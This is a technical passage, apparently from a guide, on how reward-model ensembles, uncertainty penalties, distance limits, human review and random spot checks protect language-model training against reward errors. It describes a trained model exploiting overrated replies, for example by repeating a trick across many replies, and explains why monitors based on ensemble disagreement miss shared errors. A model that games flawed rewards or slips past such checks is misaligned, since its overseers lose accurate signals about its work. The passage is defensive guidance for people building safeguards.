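Extreme pessimism can also prevent the system from identifying a good reply. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) shows that scoring each reply by its lowest plausible reward works for some problems, but in others it gives both available replies a score of zero.

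Penalties are much more useful when individual errors dominate. Swapping the example's variances gives the shared error a variance of 0.25 and the individual errors a variance of 0.75. A margin of two standard deviations of the individual errors is then 1.73. The highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good replies has an average shared error of 1.62, so the margin is just large enough on average. For random replies, it fails in about 0.03% of cases.

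### Limiting the search and asking people

Keeping the trained language model close to the original limits how much it can exploit reward errors, including those that all ensemble members share. If the penalty for moving away has weight β, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward. If the ensemble overrates a reply by one point, that reply becomes 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to other replies, when β = 1, and 148 times as likely when β = 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise find that the harm from reward errors grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

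If shared errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, ideal training raises the average shared error by the variance of those errors divided by β. In the main example, this increase is 0.75/β, which exceeds the margin of 1.0 when β is below 0.75. A team that has estimated the shared variance can use this calculation to choose a starting value for β.

A limit on distance restricts good changes as well as bad ones. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend combining it with better reward models. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, a small penalty worked well because the ensemble had already removed many errors.

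Human review adds protection only if something other than disagreement among the members can trigger it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every reply were worse than people think and every member overrated it by the same amount, the scores would be the same as they are now. The team needs an outside measurement, preferably two of different kinds, such as an exact test of the answer and a judge unrelated to the members.

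Random checks can provide such measurements with little effort. If training leads a language model to use the same trick in 60 replies, checking a random 5% of replies gives a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This works for repeated mistakes, but not for a single action that does irreversible harm.

### Choosing a safeguard from the test results

The table assumes the team has tested the ensemble on replies selected the same way as those the safeguard will handle, using true scores from people or an exact test. More than one row may apply.

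| Result on selected replies | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Ratio near 1, larger errors where spread is larger, and human scores about equal to those of a left-out member | Rely on the spread and set k from the acceptable failure rate |
| Ratio too low by a similar factor at every level of spread | Rely on the spread, but divide k by the ratio |
| Errors about equally large whatever the spread | Use a constant margin based on past errors |
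| Human scores below those of a left-out member, with a gap that grows as the search continues | Search less or strengthen the limit on distance, then collect new labels |
| Large errors where members agree, or too few labels to tell | Use a check that does not depend on disagreement |

Training the members more independently may improve the ratio of error to spread, but the team still has to test the new ensemble. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied a robot model with five ensemble members that shared 89% of their parameters. Replacing them with five separately trained models improved the ratio twofold, but neither ensemble gave reliable intervals.

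A constant margin has to allow for the selection of the highest-scoring reply. In the main example, a margin of 1.73 would fail on 2.3% of random replies, but keeping that failure rate for the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good replies requires a margin of about 3.5. The team can estimate this margin from labelled winners, using the fitted corrections in the previous section. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change which reply wins, so a constant margin helps the team decide whether to act, but they still need a better reward model or another check to choose between replies.

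The number of labelled cases limits what any of these tests can justify. If a safeguard has no failures on 300 independent labelled cases, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such cases is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, again with no failures. Few teams will have enough relevant cases for actions that could cause severe and irreversible harm, so these actions should require a person's approval even when every ensemble member gives them a high score.
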